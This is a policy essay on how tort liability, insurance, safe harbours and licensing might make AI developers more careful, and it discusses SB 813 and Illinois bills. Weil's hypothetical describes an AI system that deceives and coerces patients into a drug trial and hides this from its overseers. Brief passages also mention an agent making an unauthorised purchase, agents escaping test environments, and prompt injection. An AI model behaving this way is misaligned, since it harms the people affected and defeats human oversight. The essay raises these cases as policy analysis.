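Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks whether AI companies could survive a liability of $20 billion, about the most that insurers could cover for one company. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance but did not fund the article.) Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet, each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars, so they almost certainly could. Many start-ups probably could not, because their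 main assets were software, brands and skilled employees, who could leave. OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to judge, because investors might lend them the money or might be scared off.

Trout used figures from mid-2025, when both companies' revenues were growing very fast but neither made a profit. OpenAI's revenue was $3.7 billion in 2024, and one estimate put its loss that year at $5 billion. Neither company had a surplus to pay tens of billions in damages. If one went bankrupt, its other creditors could compete with the victims for whatever was left.

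A developer's owners still have a lot to lose. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion in March 2025, largely because of expected future profits, and a bankruptcy could wipe out that value. If OpenAI's managers count the whole $300 billion as at risk, they have reason to choose the $200 million programme under either rule, even though victims could never collect that much. Trout criticises the standard model for ignoring future profits, and doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash. Trout thinks other things distort their decisions at least as much: companies are racing for market share, rivals benefit from each other's safety research, and founders tend to be overconfident.

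However, the thresholds are higher when the necessary precautions are more expensive. Suppose a disaster would do $2 trillion of harm, and a $1 billion programme would reduce its probability from 0.1% to 0.01%. Society would be $1 billion better off if this programme replaced the $200 million one. But a developer would need about $800 billion at stake to choose it under negligence, and almost $900 billion under strict liability, and few companies have that much.

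### Oil wells and factories

Two studies of polluting industries suggest that companies take less care when they can avoid paying for the damage they cause. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) studied Texas oil and gas producers after the state tightened its rules on bonds, a form of insurance that pays for environmental damage if the producer goes bankrupt. Among small producers, environmental results improved substantially and output fell. Most of the lost output moved to larger companies with better environmental records. Trout cites the study as evidence that compulsory insurance can work.

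*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) examined the opposite change, a 1998 US Supreme Court decision, *United States v. Bestfoods*, that gave some parent companies more protection from paying for their subsidiaries' environmental clean-ups. The affected subsidiaries then increased toxic emissions by 5% to 9% relative to others. They seem to have invested less in pollution control, and the increase did not come from higher production.

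These companies were dealing with familiar hazards, so the effects may not be the same size for AI. But the second study gives a reason not to rely on a parent company's wealth. If a large technology company kept its AI work in a thinly funded subsidiary, and courts could reach only the subsidiary's assets, the parent might have as little to lose as a start-up.

### Punitive damages for near misses

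In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposes making developers pay for the risk of catastrophe before one happens. When an AI system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could easily have done far more, the court would add punitive damages for the risk of that greater harm.

In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug has trouble recruiting patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from the humans in charge. A hundred patients each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in all. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. Divided among the hundred patients, that would give each of them $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

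Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a general formula for one plaintiff's punitive damages, *S*:

*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ/*C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ/*E*ₐ).

*N* is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate. *C*ₚ is the plaintiff's ordinary damages, and *C*ₜ is the total expected harm from the developer's conduct that is small enough to compensate. *E*ₚ measures how much precautions against the plaintiff's kind of injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. It is 1 if precautions that halved the plaintiff's expected injury would also halve that risk. *E*ₐ is the average of this measure over all injuries small enough to compensate.

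In the clinical trial, the total award of $2 billion matches the risk only if the release was almost certain to lead to such a lawsuit. If the chance was one in ten, the developer would have expected to pay only $200 million for a $2 billion risk. The formula can correct for this by setting *C*ₜ to the harm expected at the time of release, which would be $1 million instead of $10 million. But that raises the total award to $20 billion, which the developer may be unable to pay.

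The $5 billion developer's choice of safety programme depends heavily on that chance. Suppose it is strictly liable and has a 10% chance of a small incident that reveals the danger, whichever programme it chooses. If it had spent only $10 million or $50 million on safety, the punitive damages would bankrupt it. If it had spent $200 million, they would be about $2 billion, which it could pay. Its total expected costs for the three programmes are $560 million, $575 million and $400 million respectively, so it chooses the $200 million programme, which is the best of the three. But if the chance of a revealing incident is only 1%, the punitive damages would bankrupt it in every case, and it goes back to the $10 million programme.

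Weil acknowledges that the scheme works badly if developers and their insurers expect such warnings to be rare, but sees no strong reason to think they will be.

Existing law is also an obstacle. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and courts are reluctant to award a high multiple of the ordinary damages. In the clinical trial, the multiple is 200. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) argues that state courts have the power to drop the recklessness requirement, but that legislation would be better because it could establish the rule before the first case. The paper also discusses putting part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund, so that less would go to plaintiffs as a windfall.

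Critics can reasonably ask how a jury would know whether the risk of catastrophe was 0.2% or 0.02%, since the lower figure would cut the award by nine-tenths. Weil suggests that technical evaluators list the ways a system could cause a catastrophe, then estimate the chance that the system is able to do each one and the chance that it would. Adding up the expected harm would give a minimum, because nobody can list every possibility. The jury would have to base its estimate on what a reasonable developer could have known at release, so it could not raise the estimate just because something went wrong.

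Weil replies that every policy on AI risk depends on such estimates, at least implicitly, and that a jury makes its estimate later than a regulator would, after a failure has revealed something about the system. The later timing is an advantage, but the first point is weaker because regulators can often manage with less precision. To decide whether to require a $50 million test, a regulator needs to know only whether the danger justifies spending that much, while a jury would have to name a figure.

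In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil adds that juries can be inaccurate as long as they do not lean in one direction, because developers respond to the average award they expect. But this fails if a developer cannot pay the larger awards. Suppose the right award is $4 billion, and half of juries would award $1 billion and the other half $7 billion. A developer with $5 billion could pay only $5 billion of the larger award, so it would expect to pay $3 billion on average.

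Developers might also learn to prevent small, visible incidents without making a catastrophe less likely. They would gain little by preventing only some of them. If the developer in the clinical trial halved the number of injured patients but left the system just as dangerous, each remaining patient would receive twice as much in punitive damages, and the total would stay at $2 billion. The *E* terms also assign more of the punitive damages to injuries whose prevention would make a catastrophe less likely. But as Weil recognises, a developer that eliminated small incidents altogether would pay no punitive damages, even if a catastrophe remained just as likely.

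### Can insurers make developers more careful?

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for models that could do more harm. A developer would then start paying for the risk as soon as it deployed the model. If it could not find an affordable policy, or persuade investors to put up enough capital instead, it could not deploy. In the AXRP interview, Weil suggests that a regulator could decide how much insurance a model needs instead of deciding whether to license it. Requiring insurance would help with developers who believe their models are harmless, because they would have to convince a more cautious insurer.

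Insurers cannot cover everything, though. Weil told AXRP that policies tend to top out at around $10 billion, and Trout estimates that one company can get at most $20 billion by combining several policies, which is a tenth of the harm in the example.

Even so, compulsory insurance could change what the $5 billion developer does. Suppose the developer is strictly liable and must buy $20 billion of cover, and the insurer charges a premium equal to its expected payout. Including the premium, the $10 million programme costs the developer $260 million, the $50 million programme $175 million and the $200 million programme $225 million, so it now chooses the $50 million programme. But if the insurer cannot tell the programmes apart and charges the same premium for all of them, the developer has no reason to spend more than $10 million on a programme.

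Insurers therefore need to find out how careful their customers are. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers nuclear plants, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and adjusts each plant's premium according to what its inspectors find. Insurers can also require precautions before selling a policy, as cyber insurers do when they insist on more than a password for logging in. For AI, Trout suggests they could require defences against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to a model in material it reads. They can also make customers bear part of each loss, or pay for safety research, as American car insurers did when they developed crash tests long before the government did.

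Insurance may not make companies safer overall, because a company that has passed its risk to an insurer has less reason to be careful, a problem known as moral hazard. In the studies that Trout reviews, insurance seems to reduce catastrophic pollution, such as leaks from underground storage tanks, but sometimes increases small, frequent pollution. Insurers pay much more attention to a few large policies than to many small ones.

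Insurers can also save money in ways that make nobody safer. A liability insurer pays out less if its customer has fewer accidents, but also if victims cannot prove their claims. Trout cites research finding that cyber insurers have helped customers hire lawyers who conceal damaging information. Negligence law makes this problem worse, because hiding evidence of carelessness can defeat a claim. An insurer that covered the whole industry might even resist better safety standards, since courts could then expect more of all its customers. For these reasons, Trout thinks insurance works better with strict liability. Ramakrishnan, by contrast, favours negligence when developers could go bankrupt.

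Competition can also weaken insurers' efforts to make customers safer, because an insurer that pays for such efforts may lose the customer to a rival with lower prices. In a new market, insurers often underprice their policies to win business and collect data. They also struggle with dangers they have not thought of. According to Trout, they have priced the risk of nuclear accidents fairly well but did not anticipate the September 2001 attacks or the business closures of the Covid pandemic.

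By late 2025, insurers were beginning to treat AI as a separate risk. Few of AI developers' ordinary policies mentioned it, but brokers expected those policies to cover most of the harms seen so far, such as false statements and copyright violations. As losses grew, more insurers were excluding AI from their policies. Start-ups such as Armilla and Testudo and established insurers such as Munich Re had begun to sell cover specifically for AI, but Trout notes that these new products covered only small and medium-sized accidents to customers. Existing policies almost always excluded warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. Developers therefore had the least insurance, and the least scrutiny from insurers, for the harms most likely to exceed their assets.

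Trout doubts that a broad requirement to buy, say, $100 million of cover would change much. The largest companies would satisfy it through captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent. Other insurers would exclude catastrophes if the law let them. Trout would instead require only the few leading developers to insure against specific catastrophes, with limits of at least $2 billion, and would not let them use captives. Insurers told Trout that cover of up to a few hundred million dollars might be available at 6% to 10% of the limit per year, but Trout expects the market to fail much above $500 million. Trout therefore proposes that the government encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and threaten to make existing insurers provide the cover jointly if the developers do not.

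The price of a $2 billion policy would do little on its own. The policy would raise the amount at stake for the $5 billion developer to $7 billion, which is still less than the $8 billion needed for strict liability to make it choose the $50 million programme. Most of the benefit would have to come from the insurer's inspections and conditions. Trout expects a specialised mutual insurer to be good at both, because developers could lend it engineers and would all suffer if any one developer caused a disaster.

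Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whose work Trout discusses, think insurers will struggle to measure the risk posed by each AI company. Trout agrees that this is hard but answers that insurers can still require known precautions and charge more for larger-scale operations. Premiums based on scale might discourage very wide deployment, but they would not reward a developer for testing a particular model well.

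Insurance also makes liability more expensive. Geistfeld (2026) points out in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that many victims already have their own insurance. If an AI product injures someone with health insurance, the developer's liability insurance covers a loss that the victim's policy covers too. Consumers pay for both, through their own premiums and higher prices. Strict liability would greatly increase this duplication, so Geistfeld argues that it could leave the public worse off even if it made AI safer. This is a serious objection to strict liability for everyday injuries, but it seems weaker for the catastrophes Trout has in mind, because most existing policies would not cover them.

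### Who pays for the rest?

In a disaster larger than any insurer can cover, the government would probably pay for much of the rescue and relief. A developer that expects this, or expects a bailout because its models are essential to the economy, has even less reason to be careful. Trout suggests that the government could charge developers in advance for acting as the insurer of last resort, with higher premiums for riskier developers. A flat charge would not give developers the same incentive to be careful. For example, the US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund gets most of its money from a fixed tax on each barrel of oil, so a careful company pays as much per barrel as a careless one.

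Weil said on the AXRP podcast that AI risk is hard to tax directly. A government can tax carbon dioxide by weight because every tonne does about the same damage, but two AI models of the same size may differ greatly in how dangerous they are, and nobody can reliably measure that difference before release. A government setting insurance premiums would have the same problem.

The best-known precedent for sharing catastrophic risk between companies and the state is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Private insurers would not cover nuclear power plants without government support. The Act required plant operators to buy as much private insurance as was available, at first $60 million, and the government promised up to $500 million more. Nobody had to pay for damage beyond the combined amount. In 1975, Congress added a second layer, under which every operator must contribute after a major accident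 at any plant.

This gave operators a financial reason to care about each other's safety, but they did not police one another effectively until after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. They then founded an institute to inspect plants, and a mutual insurer that only the institute's members can join. The inspections affect the insurer's premiums. Trout regards this as an unusually successful case of self-regulation, though one that also depends on a government regulator with the power to revoke licences. Trout suspects that operators did little before 1979 partly because they paid into the shared layer only after an accident.

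That history is relevant to a proposal for "shared residual liability", described in Lawfare, which would make frontier developers collectively liable for the losses left over from a catastrophe. Like the second layer of Price-Anderson, it would give each developer a reason to worry about its rivals. Trout thinks this might not be enough to make developers cooperate unless they also paid something in advance.

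Weil opposes using Price-Anderson as a model for AI because a cap on liability leaves the public with the risk of the largest disasters. That may be tolerable for nuclear power, since regulators know how to make plants safe, but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe. Trout is more willing to accept a high cap, because it would make insurance cheaper and because liability above a certain level probably doesn't lead companies to take more precautions.

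A liability cap affects only developers rich enough to reach it without going bankrupt. If Alphabet faced the $200 billion disaster under strict liability and could pay in full, it would choose the $200 million safety programme. With a $20 billion cap, it would do better to choose the $50 million programme, which would make the disaster five times as likely.

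## Can liability law reward thorough testing?

A developer's test results can help or hurt it in court. In *Raine*, OpenAI cites the safety scorecard it published for GPT-4o as evidence that it was careful. But plaintiffs can usually obtain a company's internal records before trial, and a report that a model sometimes encourages self-harm could become their strongest evidence. Managers who expect this have a reason not to order the test, or not to record the results.

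### Testing records as evidence against the tester

Companies already have commercial reasons not to investigate their own products, since bad news harms their reputation and attracts scrutiny. Ramakrishnan argues that lawsuits strengthen these reasons, because a record of testing creates "attack surface for plaintiffs' attorneys". The record may help prove that the product caused an injury, and it may also show that the company knew of the danger, which exposes it to punitive damages for consciously disregarding a serious risk. The same problem is familiar to lawyers from suits over toxic substances, where a manufacturer could rationally decide not to test its own chemicals.

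Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a flaw that will do $130 million of harm, of which victims would recover $40 million. Without testing, the developer expects to pay $4 million in damages. A $1 million test would be certain to reveal the flaw. If a repair costs $20 million, the developer saves money by testing, because the test and the expected cost of the repair total $3 million. But suppose the repair costs $60 million, which is still less than half the harm. A developer that knew of the flaw and didn't repair it would owe $100 million once a jury added punitive damages, so it would have to make the repair. Testing would then cost it $7 million on average, compared with $4 million for not testing, so it would prefer not to test.

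However, failing to run a test that any careful company would have run may itself be negligent. If the developer suspected a danger and avoided confirming it, a jury might even find it reckless and award punitive damages. In the example, if juries awarded $80 million against a developer that had skipped the test, skipping it would cost $8 million on average, so the developer would test.

This works for tests that a jury would expect a developer to run, but much less well for tests that look for a danger nobody else has thought of. A developer that looks for such a danger gets little credit if it finds nothing, and creates the only evidence against itself if it finds something. Yet this exploratory testing may be what society most needs. Ramakrishnan points out that the worst risks of frontier AI, such as models that escape human control, are still poorly understood, and that most of the people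 able to study them work for the developers.

Strict liability would solve only part of the problem. Evidence of what the developer knew would matter less, but it could still lead to punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering. A victim would mostly have to prove that the model caused the injury, so evidence of causation would matter even more, and the developer would have a stronger reason not to investigate whether its model had hurt anybody.

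Ramakrishnan expects these incentives to be worse in AI than in other industries. Federal agencies can make manufacturers of cars, chemicals and consumer goods report dangers, which gives those companies a reason to test even if their lawyers advise against it. No federal agency has comparable powers over AI developers. The difference has narrowed because California, New York and Illinois now require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, concludes that the three states have in effect created a national standard. But developers write the frameworks themselves, so they still decide much of what to look for.

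Ramakrishnan suggests several statutes that legislatures could consider to discourage developers from remaining ignorant of risks. A developer that wrongfully injured someone would owe extra damages if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident, and further damages if it had not hired competent, independent outsiders to check regularly for that kind of risk. After a catastrophe, the developer's officers and directors would personally owe compensation if it had hired no such outsiders. They could also be personally liable if a comparable rival used a specific precaution that the developer lacked and that might have prevented the disaster.

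Personal liability would apply to the people who decide how much to test, although no director could pay for more than a small fraction of the damage from a catastrophe. These penalties would mostly apply only after a victim had won a case, so a developer that hid an incident well enough to prevent a lawsuit would also escape the penalty for hiding it.

Knowing about a past harm can also make a developer less careful. A developer that discovers its model has already done more damage than it can pay for has little left to lose, so until the victims win in court, it may gamble on risky projects that could earn enough to save the company. Ramakrishnan concludes that changes to liability rules probably cannot cure these problems, and that the law must both require developers to investigate risks and empower independent bodies to check that they do. In a 2024 newspaper article, Ramakrishnan thought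 such regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged, but by 2026 saw them emerging.

### What testing could earn

A legislature could reward developers that test instead of punishing those that do not. A safe harbour is a rule that protects developers that meet stated conditions from some or all liability. The table compares the main forms of safe harbour with ordinary evidence of care, which needs no new law, and with rules that keep test results confidential.

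| What testing earns | Who sets the tests | What forfeits the protection | How a developer could do the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of due care | A judge or jury, after the harm | Nothing, but the jury may give the evidence little weight | Run the tests that rivals run |
| Rebuttable presumption of due care | Usually an approved certifier | Proof that the developer was careless anyway | Pass the certifier's tests and record little else |
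| Full defence | Usually an approved certifier | Intentional misconduct, or losing the certificate before the injury | Choose a lenient certifier and stop looking once certified |
| Cap on damages | A legislature, regulator or certifier | Often recklessness or gross negligence | Meet the condition and ignore any harm above the cap |
| Immunity | The legislature, which may require only published reports | Often intent or recklessness | Publish vague reports |
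| Confidentiality for test results | Often the developer itself | Using secrecy to hide fraud, or failing to report as required | Keep bad results in protected files and publish good ones |

A presumption of due care has a limited effect, because plaintiffs in negligence cases must already prove carelessness. It would mainly hurt plaintiffs who have no direct evidence of what the developer did wrong, such as those who would rely on Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine. It would do little to defeat products liability claims that do not depend on the developer's care.

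A full defence and immunity often have the same result for the victim. The developer has to raise a defence in court and show that it met the conditions, while immunity may stop the case sooner. A cap lets victims recover something, but as the last section showed, it matters only to a developer rich enough to pay more than the cap.

Confidentiality most directly addresses developers' fear that testing will create evidence against them. American law already has similar protections in a few places. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 generally bars plaintiffs from using a repair made after an accident to prove negligence, partly so that companies will not put off repairs. A 2005 federal statute protects reports that hospitals prepare for patient-safety organisations, but patients can still obtain their original medical records. A similar rule for AI might protect a developer's analysis of a near miss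 while still letting victims obtain the model's logs.

Even this would make some valid claims harder to prove. If the confidential report was the only document showing that managers knew of a flaw, the family of someone killed by that flaw might lose their case. A rule that kept results from plaintiffs but required developers to send them to a regulator would avoid some of the harm, if the regulator read them and could act. The Future of Life Institute's product bill would do almost the opposite, because it would require developers to keep and produce test results.

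### California's SB 813

The most developed attempt to reward testing was SB 813, a California bill that Fathom sponsored. Its March 2025 version would have given developers a full defence if a certified model injured someone or damaged property, unless the developer was guilty of intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general would have designated private bodies, called "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", to certify AI models and applications.

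Each certifier would have set its own tests in a plan submitted to the attorney general. The plan would have had to cover cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; manipulation of people; and models that act by themselves or escape. It would also have had to specify how developers would disclose newly detected risks to the certifier, how big an update would require a new certificate, and what would happen to developers that fell short after certification. The attorney general would have considered how rigorous the plan was and whether the certifier had qualified staff, but could not have changed the plan.

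A certifier could lose its designation if it strayed from its plan, if its methods became obsolete, or if a model it had certified caused significant harm. The last ground would have given certifiers a strong reason to be strict, but it might also have made them slow to admit that a certified model was to blame for an accident.

The committee's analysis identified several weaknesses in the bill. It required certifiers to be independent of the AI industry but did not define how independent, and each certifier would have audited its own independence. A certifier could also have designed its plan for one part of the industry and then certified models in any other. Fathom told the committee that probably only a handful of organisations, including itself, were qualified to be certifiers. Opponents of the bill included the California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California,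 whose members often represent injured people.

By May 2025, the full defence had become a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had used reasonable care, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). A victim could have won by proving that the developer was careless despite its certificate. A later version removed the presumption. An analysis from the California Legislature describes a new state commission that would have designated "independent verification organizations", which could be companies, charities, groups of universities or partnerships.

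Legislators then tried a two-level system. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes minimum standards, based on existing requirements in California law, and advanced standards for systems that went well beyond those requirements. Ordinary auditors would have had to register with the state. The verification organisations would have been "super-auditors", able to judge whether a model met the advanced standards.

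The governor approved a simpler bill on 9 September 2026 (GovBuddy, 2026). The official digests reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that the proposed commission was dropped, and the digest of the final version no longer mentions protection from liability. California's Government Operations Agency must take steps towards selecting and regulating verification organisations by 1 January 2028, and must convene working groups to help identify standards. Each organisation will report annually to the agency and the legislature, starting at least twelve months after its designation.

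BSA, a trade association for software companies, objected that SB 813 set few objective minimum qualifications for verifiers. It also thought legislators should have decided where independent verification was needed before building a system to supervise the verifiers. The first objection also matters for liability, because a jury has no reason to give much weight to a verifier's approval if that approval means little.

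In about eighteen months, SB 813 went from giving approved developers a full defence to giving them no special protection. A developer can still offer a verification organisation's approval as evidence of care, as it could any good outside test. But the plaintiff can use the same organisation's criticisms as evidence of carelessness, so the law does little about the problem Ramakrishnan describes.

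### A shield for misuse only

Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, proposes a narrower bargain in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would license private bodies to set safety and security standards, and developers could choose whether to join one. Each body would certify the developers that joined and audit them periodically. In return, certified developers would not be liable in tort when other people misused their models. They would lose this protection if they were reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The government could also withdraw the licence of any body that ignored violations.

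Under this plan, a developer would still have to pay if its agent stole from a stranger without anyone asking it to. The threat of damages would continue to encourage testing for that kind of failure, and certifiers would be responsible for making developers test for misuse. This division is sensible if courts are bad at judging misuse, and they do disagree about how far a company must guard against crimes by its customers. But for the same reason, the liability shield may be a weak reward, because a developer that expects to win most misuse cases anyway has less reason to submit to audits to avoid them.

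Lawyers would also argue about what counts as misuse. The suit over the Florida State University shooting looks like a clear example, since the gunman used ChatGPT before committing a crime. *Raine* is harder to classify. Encouraging a suicide would be a failure of the model, but under Ball's plan a certified developer could try to turn OpenAI's argument about its terms of use into a complete defence. Developers might also write broader terms of use so that more injuries counted as misuse.

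Ball's plan has some of the same weaknesses as the early version of SB 813. Developers would choose their regulator, so a private body that demanded expensive tests could lose members to a more lenient one. The government's power to withdraw licences is meant to prevent this, but officials could use it well only if they had enough expertise to recognise a weak test. Governments often lack that expertise, which is one reason for using private bodies.

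### Immunity in exchange for openness

*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, compares three ways of dealing with harm from AI agents, including a broader form of the same exchange. The "stick" is ordinary liability. The "carrot" is immunity for developers that accept measures such as outside audits and public disclosures. The "net" is a fund that compensates victims quickly without deciding who was at fault.

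The argument for protecting companies from lawsuits is that a company with no fear of being sued can be fully open about its practices, so others can spot problems before anyone is hurt. Haykel's examples help explain why even a careful developer might want this protection. In February 2025, OpenAI's experimental agent Operator spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without his permission. OpenAI had built safeguards against unapproved purchases, but they failed. In Haykel's view, harm like this may occur even if nobody was grossly negligent, and the same failure might have allowed much larger purchases.

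This does not mean that a developer should be immune. If OpenAI had to pay for unauthorised purchases, it would have a financial reason to improve the safeguards that had failed to prevent them. If it were immune, only the audit conditions, customer complaints and its reputation would give it such a reason. Haykel does not recommend immunity on its own and thinks policymakers should work out how to combine the three approaches. For instance, a fund could compensate people whom immunity prevented from suing.

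In 2026, Illinois considered a version of this exchange that required particularly little of developers. SB 3444, which OpenAI supported, would have protected developers from liability for "critical harms" if they had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). Anthropic opposed the bill, according to Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*. Weil, whom Munis interviewed, criticised it for giving almost total protection in return for a weak requirement.

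A developer could meet a requirement to publish a report without testing well. If it accurately described a few easy tests, it would have the same protection from liability as a rival that had spent ten times as much on testing. The exclusion for recklessness would remove this protection for the worst conduct but not for ordinary carelessness.

The governor of Illinois signed a different bill, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. It requires leading developers to have independent auditors check every year whether they are following their own safety frameworks (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026). OpenAI endorsed this bill too. A legislature that can require audits does not need to offer developers immunity in exchange for them. A later section discusses how much the audits achieve.

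### A danger discovered after certification

Rewards for testing before release can go wrong when a developer learns something new afterwards. Suppose a certified developer finds, six months after launch, that users can easily get its model to attack hospital computers. If the developer does nothing, there is a 5% chance of $2 billion of harm, or $100 million on average. An update that removes the danger costs $30 million. The developer could afford to pay for the harm, and the victims would sue.

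With full immunity, the developer would owe nothing if it didn't update the model, so it would have no legal reason to spend the $30 million. With a presumption of due care, victims could obtain the engineers' report on the danger and use it to show that the developer had been careless. If this worked four times out of five, the developer would expect to pay $80 million in damages, so it would make the update.

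But the presumption also gives the developer a reason to keep its engineers from writing the report. Without the report, the victims might win only one case in five. Expected damages would then fall to $20 million, and doing nothing would be cheaper than fixing the danger. Full immunity would remove the developer's reason to hide the danger, but it would also remove the reason to fix it.

A better rule might let the developer keep its immunity if it promptly reported bad news to the certifier and made the update by a deadline, but remove that immunity if it stayed silent. In the example, making the update would then cost the developer less than staying silent if victims had a more than 30% chance of proving the concealment. Protecting whistleblowers inside the company would help raise that chance.

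The March 2025 version of SB 813 came close to this but had a gap. Certifiers' plans had to provide for disclosure of newly detected risks, but the defence depended on whether the model was certified when the plaintiff was injured. A developer that reported a new danger might therefore lose its certificate and its defence, while one that stayed silent would keep both. The exception for intentional misconduct might not have helped victims, because knowing about a danger is not normally the same as intending to injure someone.

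Ball's plan and the Illinois immunity bill both deny protection for recklessness, which better describes a developer that knowingly leaves hospitals exposed. But to prove recklessness, victims would have to show what the developer knew, and the best evidence would be the engineers' report. Almost any safe-harbour exception based on the developer's knowledge therefore restores some of the incentive not to investigate. Requiring developers to look for new dangers at regular intervals, and having an outside body check that they do, would better avoid this problem.

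### Does immunity remove the reason to be careful?

The California Senate Judiciary Committee also objected to the first version of SB 813 on general grounds. It argued that the risk of liability makes people act reasonably towards others, so immunity "disincentivizes careful planning", and that immunity forces injured people to absorb losses that were not their fault. On this view, a legislature that offers immunity to encourage safety gives up one of its main tools for doing so.

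Supporters can answer that the developer must earn the immunity by exercising "heightened care", which the March version of SB 813 required certifiers to verify. If the certifier requires every test worth doing, a certified developer is already as careful as it should be. But if the certifier overlooks a precaution, immunity leaves a certified developer no legal reason to take it, whereas under ordinary liability the developer would have to worry that a jury might notice the omission.

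Immunity also affects decisions that a certificate can't easily cover, such as how widely to release a model. Even after a model has passed every test, a developer that pays nothing for accidents has less reason to release it to a few trusted customers first.

A better argument for some protection is that careful developers now get too little credit. In the earlier $2 billion example, courts wrongly blamed careful developers half the time, so testing cost the developer $26 million overall and skipping it cost $24 million. If a presumption of due care reduced such mistakes to one case in ten, testing would cost about $21 million, so the developer would test. Full immunity for certified developers would lower the figure only to $20 million. In this example, the presumption provides most of the reward that immunity would, and victims can still sue a certified developer that was careless.

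The figures would be different if the presumption had little effect on juries, which is possible because it adds so little to the plaintiff's existing burden of proof. A legislature could strengthen it, such as by requiring clear and convincing evidence of carelessness against a certified developer. But the stronger the presumption, the closer it gets to immunity and the more its effect depends on the quality of the tests.

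### The argument over a liability exemption in September 2026

This dispute reached the federal government in September 2026, after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI supported the plan. On 15 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee that the government should not give AI laboratories a liability exemption, "which is what they are asking for". He said the best way to guarantee safety was to make developers "liable for what they build and generate", and urged both houses of Congress not to consider a waiver.

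*Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (Bracken, 2026) mentions two requests from the laboratories. Amodei's essay proposed that the federal government "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" while companies developed voluntary standards, and OpenAI had earlier backed the Illinois immunity bill. The Illinois bill fits Bessent's description fairly well, although it was a state bill and covered only certain harms. Amodei's proposal does not fit, because a waiver for conversations between competitors most likely concerns antitrust law, which can punish rivals for agreeing to slow down together. Such a waiver would not by itself stop an injured person from suing Anthropic.

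Bessent repeated the charge in a television interview the following week. Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, reports that he accused the laboratories of warning about a 10% chance of destroying the world while asking the government for a "liability shield". The figure seems to come from Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who had put the risk of human extinction within a decade at no more than 10%. Bessent also held OpenAI's management responsible for the Hugging Face break-in and said the laboratories "can slow down any time they want to".

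That last remark leaves out the competitive pressure that Askell and her co-authors described. Liability helps by making a careless release more expensive for every company, but it doesn't let a company check that its rivals are also slowing down, or permit companies to agree to slow down together. President Trump had rejected new guardrails, so his administration was relying on lawsuits for work that other governments assign partly to regulators.

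Liability is also least useful in Bessent's example, because nobody could sue after an extinction. The threat of damages is more useful against smaller disasters like the Hugging Face break-in, where an exemption would remove a real incentive. By 1 October, when Graham reported on the Hawley–Murphy bill, senators were moving further from an exemption.

The criminal penalties in that bill would make Ramakrishnan's problem worse. If a laboratory found a new way for agents to escape a test environment and warned its competitors in writing, prosecutors and plaintiffs could later use the warning as evidence. An antitrust waiver would let the laboratory send the warning but would not prevent its use in court. If Congress wants laboratories to share such findings, it could protect the warnings from such use while leaving companies liable for any harm their agents do.

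## Would certifying or licensing AI safety practitioners make releases safer?

Liability puts pressure on companies, while licensing would put it on the people who build and test AI models, who could lose the right to work if they did it badly. Doctors, lawyers and bridge engineers already work under this threat. Licensing might make releases safer by keeping out people who don't know how to test a model. It might also give competent testers a reason to refuse to approve a model that isn't ready, and some protection when they refuse. Frontier developers employ many of the field's best researchers, so at these companies the power to refuse matters more than the test of competence.

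### A licence to build AI

Sharma's *AI's Hippocratic Oath* makes the most detailed proposal. One of its main examples is the rush in 2020 to build AI tools to diagnose Covid-19 or predict patients' outcomes. Developers produced hundreds within months, and built, tested and deployed some in four weeks. A later review of 731 such systems found only five that predicted adequately in studies with a low risk of bias. Another review judged none of 62 fit for clinical use. Many had basic errors in their training or testing, but hospitals were already using some.

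Under Sharma's plan, nobody could build commercial AI products without a licence. Applicants would have to complete standardised training, including courses on safety and ethics, and prove their competence. A federal board would decide which work needs a licence and would work with professional associations to set technical and ethical standards. Colleagues or members of the public could report an engineer to a disciplinary tribunal, which could impose a fine, order more training, or suspend or revoke the licence. People harmed by bad work could sue the engineer for malpractice.

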